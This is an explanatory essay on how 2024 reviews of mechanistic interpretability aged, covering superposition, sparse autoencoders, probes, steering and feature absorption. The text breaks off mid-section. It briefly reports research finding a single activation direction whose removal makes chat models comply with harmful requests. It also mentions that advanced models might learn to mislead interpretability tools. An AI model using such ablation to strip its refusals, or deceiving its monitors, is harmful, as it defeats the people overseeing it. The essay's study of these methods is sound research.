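# How quickly the 2024 reviews of mechanistic interpretability went out of date

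## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal representations and computations to explain how the network produces its behaviour. Training sets the network's millions or billions of parameters automatically, so its developers can write down every arithmetic step and still not know why those steps produce a particular answer. In 2024 several long reviews introduced the field to newcomers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) surveyed it for AI researchers and practitioners, with safety in mind. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was written for beginners such as new doctoral students. Both covered superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store information, and sparse autoencoders, a method for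 extracting that information. Judging how the reviews have aged requires some understanding of both, and of the simpler techniques used for similar purposes.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, usually called the MLP, processes the information already in the vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Inside the MLP, each entry of the vector is the output of one neuron.

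Some neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves and little else, but others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, so trying to understand a network one neuron at a time is close to hopeless.

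The alternative is to look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last and admitted that it is slightly circular.

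Researchers agree more on how models represent features. Most take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", although some researchers have criticized that result. If features are directions, an activation is a weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly it is present. Researchers read off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, which measures how far the activation points that way.

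An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them in overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. Some neurons would then be polysemantic, because there would be more features than neurons. The overlap also causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active.

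### Three features in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three colours are represented as directions in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The directions are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. After taking the readings, the network applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

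| Active features | Point in the plane | Readings (red, green, blue) | After the ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one colour is active, the other two read −0.5 and the ReLU sets them to 0, so the third feature adds no error. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and all three read 0.

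How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each colour is active independently with probability p. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give red and green an axis each, drop blue, and always guess blue's average value, for an error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 0.004, twelve times smaller than the alternative's 0.048. At p = 0.5, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. This is why superposition needs sparse features, meaning features that are absent from most inputs.

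Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements without anyone building them in. Their toy model compresses a list of n artificial features x into a smaller layer, h = Wx, and reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the trained model kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because every overlap between features then adds error that nothing filters out.

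The mathematics has held up since. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analysed a close variant of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power function, tᵐ. Without overlap, the best possible reduction in loss is of order pd, where d is the number of dimensions. With overlap and very sparse inputs, it is of order pdᵐ. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also studies the toy model, and distinguishes a partial phase, in which the model stores some features with overlap and omits others, from a full phase, in which it stores every feature.

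Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far any of this carries over to real language models. Their main evidence was that real networks have polysemantic neurons, as the toy model predicts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Bricken and colleagues trained networks so sparse that superposition was impossible and still found polysemantic neurons. They explained this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so a neuron can be polysemantic simply because that lowers the loss. Superposition has a proof of concept in small models and a good deal of theory behind it, but it remains a hypothesis for large models.

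### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employed most of the toy model's authors, had hoped to train networks without superposition and read their neurons directly. The result about sparse networks ended that hope. The remaining option was to take an ordinary trained model and work out its feature directions afterwards, a problem mathematicians call sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder solves this problem approximately, using little compute.

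A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the model under study, that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active units out of a much larger set. These units are called latents. Many papers call them features, but "latents" is the safer word because it is an open question whether a latent matches a feature that the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation samples from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

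The encoder comes first. It subtracts a fixed offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a weight matrix with one row per latent, and adds an adjustable threshold for each. A ReLU then sets every negative result to zero, so that most latents are off for any given token:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The decoder holds one direction dᵢ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds everything up to form a copy of the original activation:

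x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. It keeps the autoencoder from discarding information, but on its own it would be useless for interpretation. With thousands of latents and only 512 numbers to rebuild, there are countless ways to get a good copy, and nearly all of them have hundreds of latents on at once. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents and so favours descriptions that use few of them. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. If it is too low, the latents become less distinct, and if it is too high, the copy gets poor. The directions dᵢ have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer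 latents, by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match.

The colours show what the penalty does. A dark red (red at 1/3, no green or blue) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3 each) both land on the point (1/3, 0). An autoencoder that had learned the three colour directions could rebuild the point perfectly from either description, but the penalty for salmon is seven times as large, so training favours the dark red, even if the input was salmon. The method therefore recovers the true features only to the extent that they are sparse.

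Neither term rewards a latent for being meaningful to a person or for affecting what the model does next. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied on several signals, starting with whether the latents looked sensible on inspection.

Training produces latents that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, a person collects passages on which it fires, weakly as well as strongly, notes which next tokens it makes more likely, and writes a description that covers both. In Bricken and colleagues' test, one of the authors scored latents and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which was which. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not form a guess about it. Language models can also label latents in bulk. Claude wrote a description from some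 examples, then used only that description to predict where the latent would fire on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. These scores measure how readable a latent is, but they are little evidence of whether it is useful.

### Linear probes, steering and circuits

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one chosen concept. To detect harmful requests, for example, she would collect harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activation on each, and fit a direction w and a threshold so that the dot product with w separates the two groups. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability and takes little compute. However, the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples, and a probe can pick up information that is present in the activations but that the model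 never uses. Elhage and colleagues added another worry in 2022. Unrelated features overlap under superposition, so even a basic comparison between an activation and known examples of deception could mislead. Researchers hoped to avoid both the need for labels and the overlap by using sparse autoencoders, which train without labels and are supposed to separate the features.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, or by altering a latent, while it runs. The vector can be as simple as the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher turns a latent up or down, and the decoder converts this into a change in the activations. Bricken and colleagues gave their model a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, held a latent for Arabic script at the highest value they had observed, and let the model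 continue. For the latents they tried this on, the generated text matched the label. Steering therefore also tests a label, because a latent that only reflected patterns in the training text would not be expected to change the output in the way the label predicts.

Features alone do not explain how a model gets from input to output, so researchers also look for circuits, which Rai and colleagues describe as computational pathways that connect features or components and bring about a specific behaviour. Their example is a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated text. When "Mr Dursley" has appeared once and "Mr D" appears again, one head has recorded that "urs" followed "D" the first time, and the other uses that record to predict "urs". A standard way to find circuits is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The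 Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the second prompt again with one activation replaced by its value from the first run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows which parts matter, but not what each part means. If the parts are polysemantic neurons, their meanings may have no short description. Many researchers hoped that latents would make better building blocks, and transcoders, a later variant, go further in that direction.

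### Why expectations rose in 2023 and 2024

Two papers published within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023 explain the mood in which the reviews appeared. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) applied the method to language models with more than one layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in far greater detail. One of their latents fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron behaved similarly.

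They also measured how much of the layer the latents captured by replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's copy. The copy preserved 79% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and the largest autoencoder's copy preserved 94.5%. They advised taking those figures "with a significant grain of salt", partly because the last few per cent might need an enormous number of rare latents. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and also found many readable latents, but more than half of his fell into a cluster that almost never fired and that he could not interpret.

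In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Anthropic judged that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder for one layer of 10,000 neurons, with a hundred latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model itself. But large laboratories are good at that sort of problem, and in May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use.

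Elhage and colleagues had argued that a complete list of a model's features would help with AI safety, because it would let researchers begin to make claims about what the model would never do, including harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. A probe can't support such claims, because it finds only what its maker looked for. By the middle of 2024, sparse autoencoders had worked on a toy example, a small transformer and a commercial model. Nobody had yet compared them at scale, on practical tasks, with techniques that need less compute, so reviews written then could not report such a comparison.

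## What the reviews of 2024 told a newcomer

A newcomer to mechanistic interpretability in the summer of 2024 could choose from three long reviews, none more than a few months old. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, by Bereska and Gavves, came out in April. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), came next and gave a more technical introduction that concentrated on GPT-style models. Rai and colleagues' review followed in July. That month Neel Nanda, who by then had a team at Google DeepMind, also posted an informal reading list with comments on each paper, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (Nanda, 2024). It was written for people with limited time who wanted to catch up quickly.

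| Text | First posted | Intended reader | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | AI researchers and practitioners, with safety in mind | Concepts, methods, current research, relevance to safety, challenges, future directions |
| Ferrando and colleagues | May 2024 | Readers who want the technical detail | Finding what caused a prediction, decoding what activations contain, known mechanisms, tools |
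| Rai and colleagues | July 2024 | Beginners | By research task, in the revised text |
| Nanda's list | July 2024 | Newcomers short of time | Papers by topic, with the most important in bold |

Authors can replace a paper posted online at any time, and all three teams did, so some sentences in these reviews may have been added after the first version. Bereska and Gavves posted the third version of their review, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, on 23 August 2024. It describes sparse autoencoders as "scalable to state-of-the-art models" and able to detect safety-relevant features. It cites Anthropic's May work on Claude 3 Sonnet for this, so the April version can't have made the claim in this form. An undated web version of the review doesn't make the claim. It mentions only better readability scores and a few applications, and calls the method "an actively researched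 area".

Rai and colleagues' review is harder to date because the text in circulation is a later revision. Its wording on sparse autoencoders may differ from what a beginner read in July 2024, so it is safer to treat that wording as the review's eventual position than as evidence of what people believed in 2024.

The texts also differ in how much space they give sparse autoencoders. Bereska and Gavves give them eight paragraphs and a boxed explanation, compared with four paragraphs for ordinary probing. Nanda recommends eight papers in the sparse autoencoder section of his list, more than in any other section of the main list, and all eight were less than a year old at the time. Ferrando and colleagues organise the whole range of techniques under two main headings, locating the causes of a prediction and decoding what activations contain, and don't put sparse autoencoders at the centre.

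### Two definitions of a feature

Bereska and Gavves defined features as the units of a network's representation that do not break down into simpler, independent factors, and compared them to the cells of an organism. They built their account on these units. Features combine into circuits, and circuits that recur across models and tasks form what they called motifs. They deliberately did not require features to be understandable to people, because a network might use patterns that mean nothing to us. Adversarial examples suggest that some networks do, since a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer.

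In a footnote, Ferrando and colleagues instead defined features as units of information in a model's activations that represent "human-interpretable input properties". The difference matters for judging sparse autoencoders. A latent that fires on Arabic script and little else plausibly counts as a feature under this definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* would also require it to be a unit that the model itself uses, which a readable label doesn't establish.

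Both the longer review and the reading list relied on superposition. Bereska and Gavves called it a hypothesis, and noted that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally, from redundancy in the network. They wanted researchers to check how realistic the toy models were. Nanda was less guarded, calling superposition "a core principle/problem in model internals", though he introduced the details with "we believe" and criticized the original paper for studying only toy models.

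His list pointed to two studies of real language models. In the first, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. They found single neurons that detected French text, whereas many polysemantic neurons together detected compounds such as "social security". In the second, Nanda's group studied how MLP layers store facts. The layers held many more facts than they had neurons, as expected under superposition, but the group failed to work out how the layers stored them. A newcomer who read both studies would have found some evidence for superposition in language models, but no worked example in a large one.

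The other foundation was the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features are directions in activation space. Bereska and Gavves judged that the evidence "largely supports" it in many contexts. Probes, steering vectors and word embeddings all work better than they would if features were usually something else. The review also described a serious test that the hypothesis had survived. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello, then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear probes could not recover it when the labels were "black" and "white", but non-linear ones could. Nanda later showed that linear probes worked well with the labels "my piece" and "the opponent's piece", so the model did represent the board linearly.

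The main counterexample came from Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. A circle suits questions such as which day comes four days after Friday, because a count that passes Sunday has to start again at Monday. It also needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. Interventions on the circles confirmed that the models used them to answer such questions. Bereska and Gavves accepted this as "a clear and convincing existence proof" and told readers to treat linearity as a useful simplification. They did not explain what it meant for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder gives each latent one direction, so it could cover the circle of days with, say, one latent per day, but you couldn't tell from its output that the seven latents form a circle.

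### The case for sparse autoencoders

In their chapter on concepts, Bereska and Gavves wrote that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "aim to find the true, disentangled features" of a model. In the methods chapter, they went further and wrote that mathematical results "support SAEs' ability to uncover true, disentangled features". One of these results shows that autoencoders can recover the features behind a set of data if those features are sparse and never negative. Another gives conditions under which the data has only one sparse description and a little noise changes that description only slightly.

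Both results show that the method works on data with a certain structure. A newcomer would want to know whether a language model's activations have that structure, and neither result shows that they do. If they don't, the method can fail as it did with the salmon input, which an autoencoder represents as dark red.

The boldest claim is in a table that compares eleven families of methods. Bereska and Gavves classified each family by whether it observes or intervenes, when researchers apply it, whether it explains single parts or the whole network, and how comprehensive it is. They call a method comprehensive if it moves towards a complete explanation of a model's behaviour, and partial if it gives insight into specific components. Five of the rows show how sparse autoencoders compared.

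| Method | Observes or intervenes | Scope | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Observes | Local and global | Partial and comprehensive |
| Logit lens (reading intermediate activations as if they were the final output) | Observes | Global | Partial |
| Sparse autoencoders | Observes | Local and global | Comprehensive |
| Activation patching | Intervenes | Local | Partial |
| Causal abstraction (testing whether a network behaves like a simpler causal model) | Intervenes | Global | Comprehensive |

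Sparse autoencoders are the only observational method rated "Comprehensive" without qualification. Bereska and Gavves gave no specific reason for that rating, and noted that the ratings reflect general tendencies. They explained that they listed the scope as both local and global because sparse autoencoders break down the activations of individual neurons but "aim to disentangle features across the entire model", which is again a goal. A single autoencoder covers the activations at one place in the network, so describing a whole model takes many of them, and each reproduces its activations with some error.

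One result on Nanda's list should have made a careful reader doubt the rating. Templeton and colleagues found that the chance of their Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders having a latent for a concept rose along an S-shaped curve with the concept's frequency in the training data and the number of working latents. An autoencoder of a given size therefore tends to miss rare concepts. Nanda "really loved" this result because it was so clean, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to list everything a model might do, since the most dangerous concepts could well be rare.

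Bereska and Gavves also saw "particular promise" in using latents as the parts of circuits, and cited several projects that combined sparse autoencoders with automated searches for circuits. In their chapter on future directions, they called it "critical" to scale sparse autoencoders so that they would extract good features from frontier models automatically. They argued for this partly on safety grounds, supporting enumerative safety, the plan of Elhage and colleagues to list all of a model's features. In the same passage, they warned that complex tools might become hard for people to interpret.

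In their revised text, Rai and colleagues were at least as positive. They called sparse autoencoders "a dominant approach" for open-ended study, where a researcher wants to know what a model represents without having a particular concept in mind. They also treated a lower reconstruction loss as a sign of greater faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects more accurately what happens inside the model. They were right that a poor reconstruction means the latents have missed something. But a good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents match the model's features, because the dark red and the salmon descriptions both have a reconstruction loss of zero. Experiments were needed to find out whether the loss is a good guide in practice.

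### Older methods and what the reviewers held against them

The first of Bereska and Gavves's two complaints about probes was that a powerful probe can learn to work out a concept itself, and its success then reveals more about the probe than about the model. They thought the linear representation hypothesis largely solved this. If features are directions, a linear probe is enough to find them, and its failure suggests that the feature is absent. That inference needs care, because a linear probe failed on the Othello model only because the researchers chose the wrong labels.

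Bereska and Gavves's second complaint was the familiar one that a probe may find information the model never uses. They called probing "primarily observational" and wanted researchers to follow it with an intervention. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to sparse autoencoders, which their table classes as observational. They knew this, and later recommended activation patching to test whether a sparse autoencoder's latents have any causal effect. But they didn't list the problem among the limitations when they described sparse autoencoders. A newcomer who read only the pages on each technique would have thought the problem was specific to probes.

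Contrast-consistent search, by Collin Burns and colleagues, tries to find what a model believes without using labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Farquhar and colleagues showed that arbitrary features can meet this requirement equally well, so the search could find a direction that tracks whether a distracting word such as "banana" was in the prompt. Bereska and Gavves therefore doubted that the approach would scale. Sparse autoencoders run a similar risk because they also train without labels, and their objective may have solutions other than the one researchers want.

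Rai and colleagues divided the work more evenly in their revised text, recommending probing for concepts the researcher already knows and sparse autoencoders for unknown ones. A newcomer who followed this advice to detect harmful requests would have trained a probe. The advice did not settle whether sparse autoencoders could also outperform probes on known concepts, as some researchers hoped.

The *Primer* taught a different set of older methods, and these have no need of sparse autoencoders at all. Ferrando and colleagues started from the fact that every attention head and every MLP adds its output to a running total. Let e be the vector for the last token as it enters the model and c₁, c₂, … the vectors that the components add. The model's score for a candidate next token is the dot product of the final total with that candidate's own vector u, which gives

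score = e·u + c₁·u + c₂·u + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the token's score. If the terms are 0.5, 2 and −1, the score is 1.5, and the component that contributed 2 did the most to promote the token. Because models rescale activations before using them, the split is exact only if the rescaling factor is treated as a constant. Nanda warned that the technique misses any effect a component has by influencing later layers.

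Activation patching catches those indirect effects, but it can make a component that matters appear not to. When researchers disable one component, later components sometimes compensate for the loss, which Bereska and Gavves discussed as the "hydra effect". These methods also don't explain what the numbers inside a component mean. Ferrando and colleagues gave a reason to start with neurons. The non-linear function inside an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons more likely than other directions to have a meaning of their own. Most neurons could still be polysemantic, though. The argument also only favors neurons over random directions, and the alternative in 2024 was the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned.

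### The warnings in the reviews

None of the reviewers presented sparse autoencoders as a finished technique. Rai and colleagues cautioned that research on them was at an early stage. The most serious problem that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described was that nobody has a list of a language model's real features to check the latents against. Researchers had found three partial substitutes, including building toy models with features they chose themselves and training language models on transcripts of chess or Othello, where the board supplies a natural set of properties the model ought to track.

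The third was to use a task that researchers already understood fairly well. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", a model should continue with "Mary", and earlier work had traced which parts of a small model do this. Makelov, Lange and colleagues, whose paper Nanda counted among his favourites, trained sparse autoencoders on every attention head and layer of that model. They tested whether changing a few latents could make the model give the answer to a different sentence, and whether the latents detected the expected features, such as each name and its position. They also used labels to learn directions for the same features, which gave them a standard for judging the autoencoders that most evaluations lacked. Even so, they could not be sure that their list of expected features was complete, because the model might also have used something like the gender of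 the names.

A more technical flaw is shrinkage, or feature suppression, where the autoencoder systematically underestimates how strongly a feature is present. It follows directly from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that an activation contains one feature with strength a, and the autoencoder has a latent with exactly the right direction. It chooses the latent's strength f to minimize

(a − f)² + λf

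The minimum is at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Bereska and Gavves mentioned a remedy by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the gated sparse autoencoder, which computes which latents are on separately from how strong they are. According to Nanda, whose team developed it, it matched the reconstruction quality of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with half as many active latents. Researchers at OpenAI used a simpler rule, keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero. These changes improved autoencoders by the usual measures but did not address the lack of ground truth.

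Bereska and Gavves also doubted the field's standards of evidence. They complained that papers rely on a few convincing examples and that researchers test too many techniques only on small models under ideal conditions. Proxy measures could mislead too, because a measure tends to stop being good when researchers make it a target. They warned that people who overestimate interpretability might neglect other safety work or trust AI systems they shouldn't. They asked for tests on unfamiliar inputs, tests of whether a method lets researchers control a model (by removing an implanted backdoor, for instance), and tests that replace parts of a network with the proposed explanation. They did not ask for a comparison with the simplest method that could do the same job.

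Bereska and Gavves's largest reservation was about the goal itself. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability "aims to completely specify a neural network's computation", possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode, but their chapter on challenges raised "fundamental questions" about whether this is feasible for complex models. They thought a network's concepts may not correspond to human ones, and that this gap could widen as architectures change or narrow as models become more capable. Advanced models might even learn to mislead interpretability tools. They still called for thorough reverse engineering in their chapter on future directions.

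Bereska and Gavves gave transcoders one sentence, at the end of their discussion of sparse autoencoders. They described them as an alternative that approximates an MLP layer with a wider and sparser one, and as "another path to interpretable feature discovery". This is accurate, but it leaves out the main attraction, which is that transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent leads to another. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point, so a researcher tracing that connection still has to analyze the original MLP with its polysemantic neurons. A transcoder replaces the MLP with latents that connect the layer's input to its output.

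Nanda, who had supervised the work, wrote in his list that transcoders "perform about as well as SAEs, and make circuit analysis much easier". He added that the researchers had hoped to read circuits directly from the weights, without running the model on particular inputs. They had struggled to do this because many pairs of latents had strongly aligned weights but never fired together.

### Nanda's advice on when to use sparse autoencoders

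Nanda was as enthusiastic as any of the reviewers, and called sparse autoencoders one of "the most promising tools in mech interp right now". He was also more specific than the others about what could turn out to be wrong. He described readable latents as a hope that experience so far seemed to support. He pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had studied a one-layer model, where features feed straight into the output and would be expected to be linear, although later work on larger models supported their results. His impression was that the latents of the autoencoder OpenAI had trained on GPT-4 were not very interpretable, though he had not looked into it properly.

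Nanda's most useful warning was that people who want to steer a model "probably don't need to bother" with a sparse autoencoder. Many had concluded that they needed one after Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude in May 2024. This was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up so far that the model brought the bridge into everything. The demonstration showed that the latent had a real and fairly abstract effect on the model, but not that a latent steers better than a prompt or a simple steering vector.

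He described one result of that simpler technique as one of the more compelling practical uses of model internals. Without using a sparse autoencoder, Andy Arditi and colleagues, also under his supervision, had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones, with little damage to their other abilities. Removing the direction worked about as well as retraining a model to stop refusing, and was easier.

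Nanda considered the practical use of sparse autoencoders "a big open problem". The closest thing to a success was an experiment by Sam Marks and colleagues on a probe that had learned a gender bias from its training data. They reduced the bias by using latents to find and remove the signals that the probe should have ignored. Nanda proposed testing whether sparse autoencoders could beat existing baselines "in a fair fight on at least some real-world tasks", as they should if they are as useful as their supporters think. This test is more useful than anything in the longer reviews for deciding whether to rely on the method, because it specifies a result that would count against the method.

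He also expected both the understanding of sparse autoencoders and the best ways of using them to be "substantially different in a year or two". A careful reader of all four texts in 2024 would have found most of the relevant doubts, but they were scattered, while the optimistic claims appeared in more prominent places.

### Eight claims to check against later evidence

The claims below are in plain words, without the qualifications above. The fifth and part of the sixth depend on the revised text of Rai and colleagues, so they may date from after 2024.

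1. Language models store more features than they have dimensions, and this is a major reason why single neurons are so hard to interpret.
2. Most features are directions in activation space, with a few exceptions such as the days of the week.
3. Sparse autoencoders can uncover the features that a model really uses.
4. Sparse autoencoders give a comprehensive picture of what a model represents, where most other methods give a partial one.
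5. The lower an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, the more faithfully it describes the model.
6. Probes are for concepts that a researcher already has in mind, and they reveal only what information is present. For finding unknown concepts, sparse autoencoders are the method to use.
7. Sparse autoencoders are among the most promising tools in the field, they work on state-of-the-art models, and scaling them up further is critical for safety.
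8. The field should aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. The latents of sparse autoencoders are promising parts from which to build circuits, and transcoders are one alternative.

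## Early doubts about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features

Bereska and Gavves told newcomers that sparse autoencoders can uncover a model's true features. Between September 2024 and February 2025, several teams tested this idea, and their results mostly counted against it. Almost all of these results came too late for Nanda's July 2024 list and for the last 2024 version of Bereska and Gavves's review, from August. Rai and colleagues revised their review later and could have taken some of the results into account.

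In December, Nanda (2024) used *Sparse Autoencoders*, an invited talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, to ask how well the method had worked over the past year, what its biggest problems were and what the field should do next. The abstract lists these questions without answering them, so it suggests that they were open, but not that he had given up on the method. Only five months earlier, he had recommended sparse autoencoders as one of the field's most promising tools.

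### Latents that miss cases they should catch

Reviewers already knew of one complication, called feature splitting. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger autoencoders in 2023, some latents split into narrower ones. A latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Feature splitting is fairly harmless as long as the narrower latents together cover everything the broad one did.

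In September 2024, a few weeks after the last version of Bereska and Gavves's review, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that sparse autoencoders often don't find a model's own features. They tested an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another. They then used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, to look for latents that tracked each letter.

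Some first-letter features had split harmlessly. One autoencoder had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. S was more of a problem in another autoencoder. One latent there fired on most words beginning with S, and anyone who read through examples would have labelled it "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter.

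The autoencoder had a separate latent for "short" in its various forms, which fired in place of the main "starts with S" latent. Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). That was about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the direction. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent.

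The sparsity penalty causes it. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The word "sun" then has the activation s, and "short" has s + h, because "short" always starts with S. There are two ways to rebuild both words perfectly:

| Directions of the two latents | Strengths on "sun" | Strengths on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
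| s and h (separate) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| s and s + h (absorbed) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The separate latents are easier to understand, but the absorbed ones have the lower loss. If p is the share of inputs with both features and q the share with only the broad one, the average penalty is p(2 − δ) + q, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, which training minimizes. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. This proof allows the direction s + h to be longer than 1, which the usual constraint on the decoder forbids. With the constraint, the "short" latent needs a strength of about 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents.

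Chanin and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another. The features were sparse and each had its own direction, so they met the conditions under which the method is supposed to work. Language has many similar hierarchies, such as dogs all being animals.

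Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, several hundred of them, including some they trained themselves on small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, but changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases where the main latent was completely off and a single other latent clearly fired in its place. But spelling is a narrow task, and we can't infer from their figures how often absorption affects a concept like deception. If it does affect deception, a latent labelled "deception" could stay off for the kind of deception that has its own latent. Readers couldn't tell this from the label, because people write labels from passages on which a latent fires.

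### No single set of latents

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a set of units canonical if it was unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, and two from Gemma Scope. The GPT-2 Small autoencoders had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

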